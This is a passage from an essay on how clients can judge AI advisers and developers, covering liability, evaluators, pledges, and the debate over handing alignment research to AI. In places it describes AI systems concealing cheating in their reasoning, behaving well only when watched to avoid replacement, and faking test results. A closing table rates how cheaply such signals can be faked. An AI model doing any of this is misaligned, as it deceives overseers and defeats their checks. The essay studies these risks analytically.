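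If a developer punishes a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may only stop mentioning it. A developer who wants to use the reasoning as evidence has to avoid punishing the model for what it writes there.

### An adviser with nothing to lose

The deposit in the earlier example worked because the engineer owned 200,000 euros and wanted to keep the money. An AI system normally has no house behind the wall, no licence to lose and no savings for a court to seize, so any fine falls on its developer or the client who used it.

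The developer could threaten to retrain or replace a system that misbehaves. This threat matters only to a system that cares about its future, and developers replace their models often anyway. In laboratory experiments, experts stopped protecting their reputations as soon as they had little left to earn from them. A system that expected to be replaced within months would also have little to gain from protecting its reputation.

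The threat of replacement may not separate good systems from bad ones. A system that cares only about its clients might accept replacement by a better one. A system with a long-term plan of its own would have a strong reason to avoid being replaced, so it would take more care to behave well whenever it might be watched.

In principle, an AI system could own money that a court would take away if the system cheated. But the money would work as a deposit only if the system wanted to keep it, and the client would have to know how much the system wanted to. He can make a fair guess about a human engineer because he knows what people generally want.

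### What the developer can put at stake

The developer does have assets, so it can send costly signals of its own. These signals are evidence about the developer's honesty and care, but a careful, honest developer can still be wrong about its model.

Liability works best as a signal where mistakes come to light. Suppose a firm earns 5,000 euros per client and promises to pay one million whenever a court finds its system's advice unsound. A firm whose advice fails in court once in 1,000 cases expects to pay 1,000 euros per client, while one whose advice fails once in 50 cases expects to pay 20,000 and would lose money on the offer. But a careless firm that believes it is careful will make the offer anyway, and so can a firm that doesn't have the money to pay. The promise means little for the flood wall, because no court could establish the right height.

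A firm with something to hide risks more by inviting outside evaluators, but only if the evaluators choose the tests, examine the version that clients use, and may publish bad results without the firm's permission. The invitation shows that the firm does not expect an embarrassing result. The evaluators' findings are evidence about the model itself, subject to the limits of tests described above.

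A firm that shelves a finished model for safety reasons gives up revenue, which is some evidence that it takes its own tests seriously. But the real reason may be that the model was too expensive to run or not good enough to sell. Even if the firm is sincere, its decision suggests that the shelved model was unsafe, and the client learns very little about the one the firm still offers.

Pledges are worth only as much as the firm would lose by breaking them. If a firm can withdraw a promise with a blog post, it will be most tempted to when a competitor is catching up, which is also when clients most need the promise. OpenAI said it had followed its independent advisory group's guidelines for the October release. But Engadget notes that the firm left out the computing time for individual problems, which the group had asked for. Leech and colleagues also found prompts for only ten of the results.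 The firm also promised to record corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public. That promise is more useful to a client than a general commitment to openness, because anybody can see whether the firm keeps it.

### Buying expertise that one lacks

Some AI developers hope to hand over research on making advanced AI systems safe, which they can't yet do themselves. This has led to a dispute about whether clients can buy expertise they can't judge.

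johnswentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that such purchases go wrong by default. He illustrates this with a comedy sketch in which clients ask an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green or transparent ink. They don't know what they need or what is possible. They can't learn by trial and error either, because they would not notice that anything had gone wrong.

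Jonathan Paulson replied that this argument proves too much. He said that Tim Cook could not design an iPhone, but Apple still makes them, because checking work is often easier than doing it. johnswentworth answered that when outsourcing succeeds, it is usually because the buyer could have done each part himself, the product is standardised, or other experts keep the seller in line, as doctors do with each other. He gave the example of his uncle, who hired a programmer to write an app for his business and could tell that it was slow and full of errors, but did not know how to find a better programmer.

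Another commenter pointed out that some results are easy to judge even when the work is not. Anyone could see whether astronauts had returned from the moon. Louis XV of France could not have bought a smallpox vaccine in the same way, because no one then had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked. johnswentworth largely agreed, and added that people can learn to check more by studying the problem themselves.

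Steven Byrnes argued that if people can't recognise a good solution, they can't find one by themselves either, so the argument counts equally against leaving the work to humans. The reply was that people who want to outsource the problem have usually not tried very hard to understand it. Holden Karnofsky said that this did not describe him, and that researchers should work on the problem now, partly so that they can supervise AI systems later.

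In 2025, Joshua Clymer argued for passing the task on to AI agents, starting with ones only somewhat more capable than the people supervising them. Developers would first train the agents on tasks with checkable results, then train them to imitate how people improve their views over time. Before relying on an agent, they would test whether it revises its opinions in response to new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do. If the agent passes, isn't seriously faking its good behaviour, and seems likely to stay safe as it works, he expects it to do about as well as humans would with much more time.

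Clymer's plan answers the common objection that an AI system trained on judges' ratings will write reassuring essays if judges like them. He wants the system to copy how people correct their mistakes, instead of their present conclusions. But his critics ask why success on checkable tasks should carry over to a task that nobody can check. They are right to ask, since the engineer's excellent record on small floods may not carry over to a large one.

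Vanessa Kosoy believes that checking a solution is easier than inventing one, and notes that otherwise even someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone. The AI reviewers found the faults in the agents' papers, which slightly supports her view. But she can also easily imagine an overconfident developer asking its own AI for advice and getting an overconfident plan.

Clymer's argument depends heavily on the agent not faking its good behaviour, which is the hardest thing to establish with any of the signals above. The case for outsourcing is much stronger for work that a client can check separately, such as a proof, a program or a list of faults in somebody else's plan. One commenter suggested extending this to harder problems by training a system only on texts written before some scientific breakthrough, such as Claude Shannon's theory of information, and seeing whether it reaches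 the same idea. Success would demonstrate real ability, but it would leave the system's motives as uncertain as before, and history offers few suitable cases.

### What each signal costs to fake

| Signal | What it shows | What faking it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent argument | Persuasive skill | Almost nothing |
| Complete Lean proof | The formal statement is true | A flaw in Lean, or a changed statement that nobody notices |
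| Proof in ordinary prose | Little until experts have read it | A plausible text |
| Research graded by experts on the same unpublished question | Competence at that kind of work | Deceiving people who know the question well |
| Acceptance by a conference | Some competence | Many submissions and silence about the failures |
| Stated values | Knowledge of what clients like to hear | Nothing |
| Published objective, checked by an inspector | The developer's instructions | Hiding instructions from the inspector |
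| Good behaviour in tests | Good motives or fear of detection | Little if the system can recognise a test, real gains if it can't |
| A gain given up | Restraint at those stakes | That gain, which may be small beside later ones |
| Agreement among copies | Consistency | Computing time |
| Clean written reasoning | No openly stated bad plan | Little, especially after training on the reasoning |
| Clean internal measurements | No known sign of deception | Probably a lot, but nobody knows how much |
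| Developer accepts liability | The firm expects few proven failures | Damages, if courts can recognise a failure and the firm can pay |
| Developer invites outside evaluators | The firm expects no embarrassing findings | Exposure, if the evaluators are free to publish |
| Developer shelves a model | The firm will give up some revenue | The lost revenue, which is small if the model would not have sold |
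| Developer makes a pledge it can revoke | The firm's present intentions | Bad publicity when it breaks the pledge |
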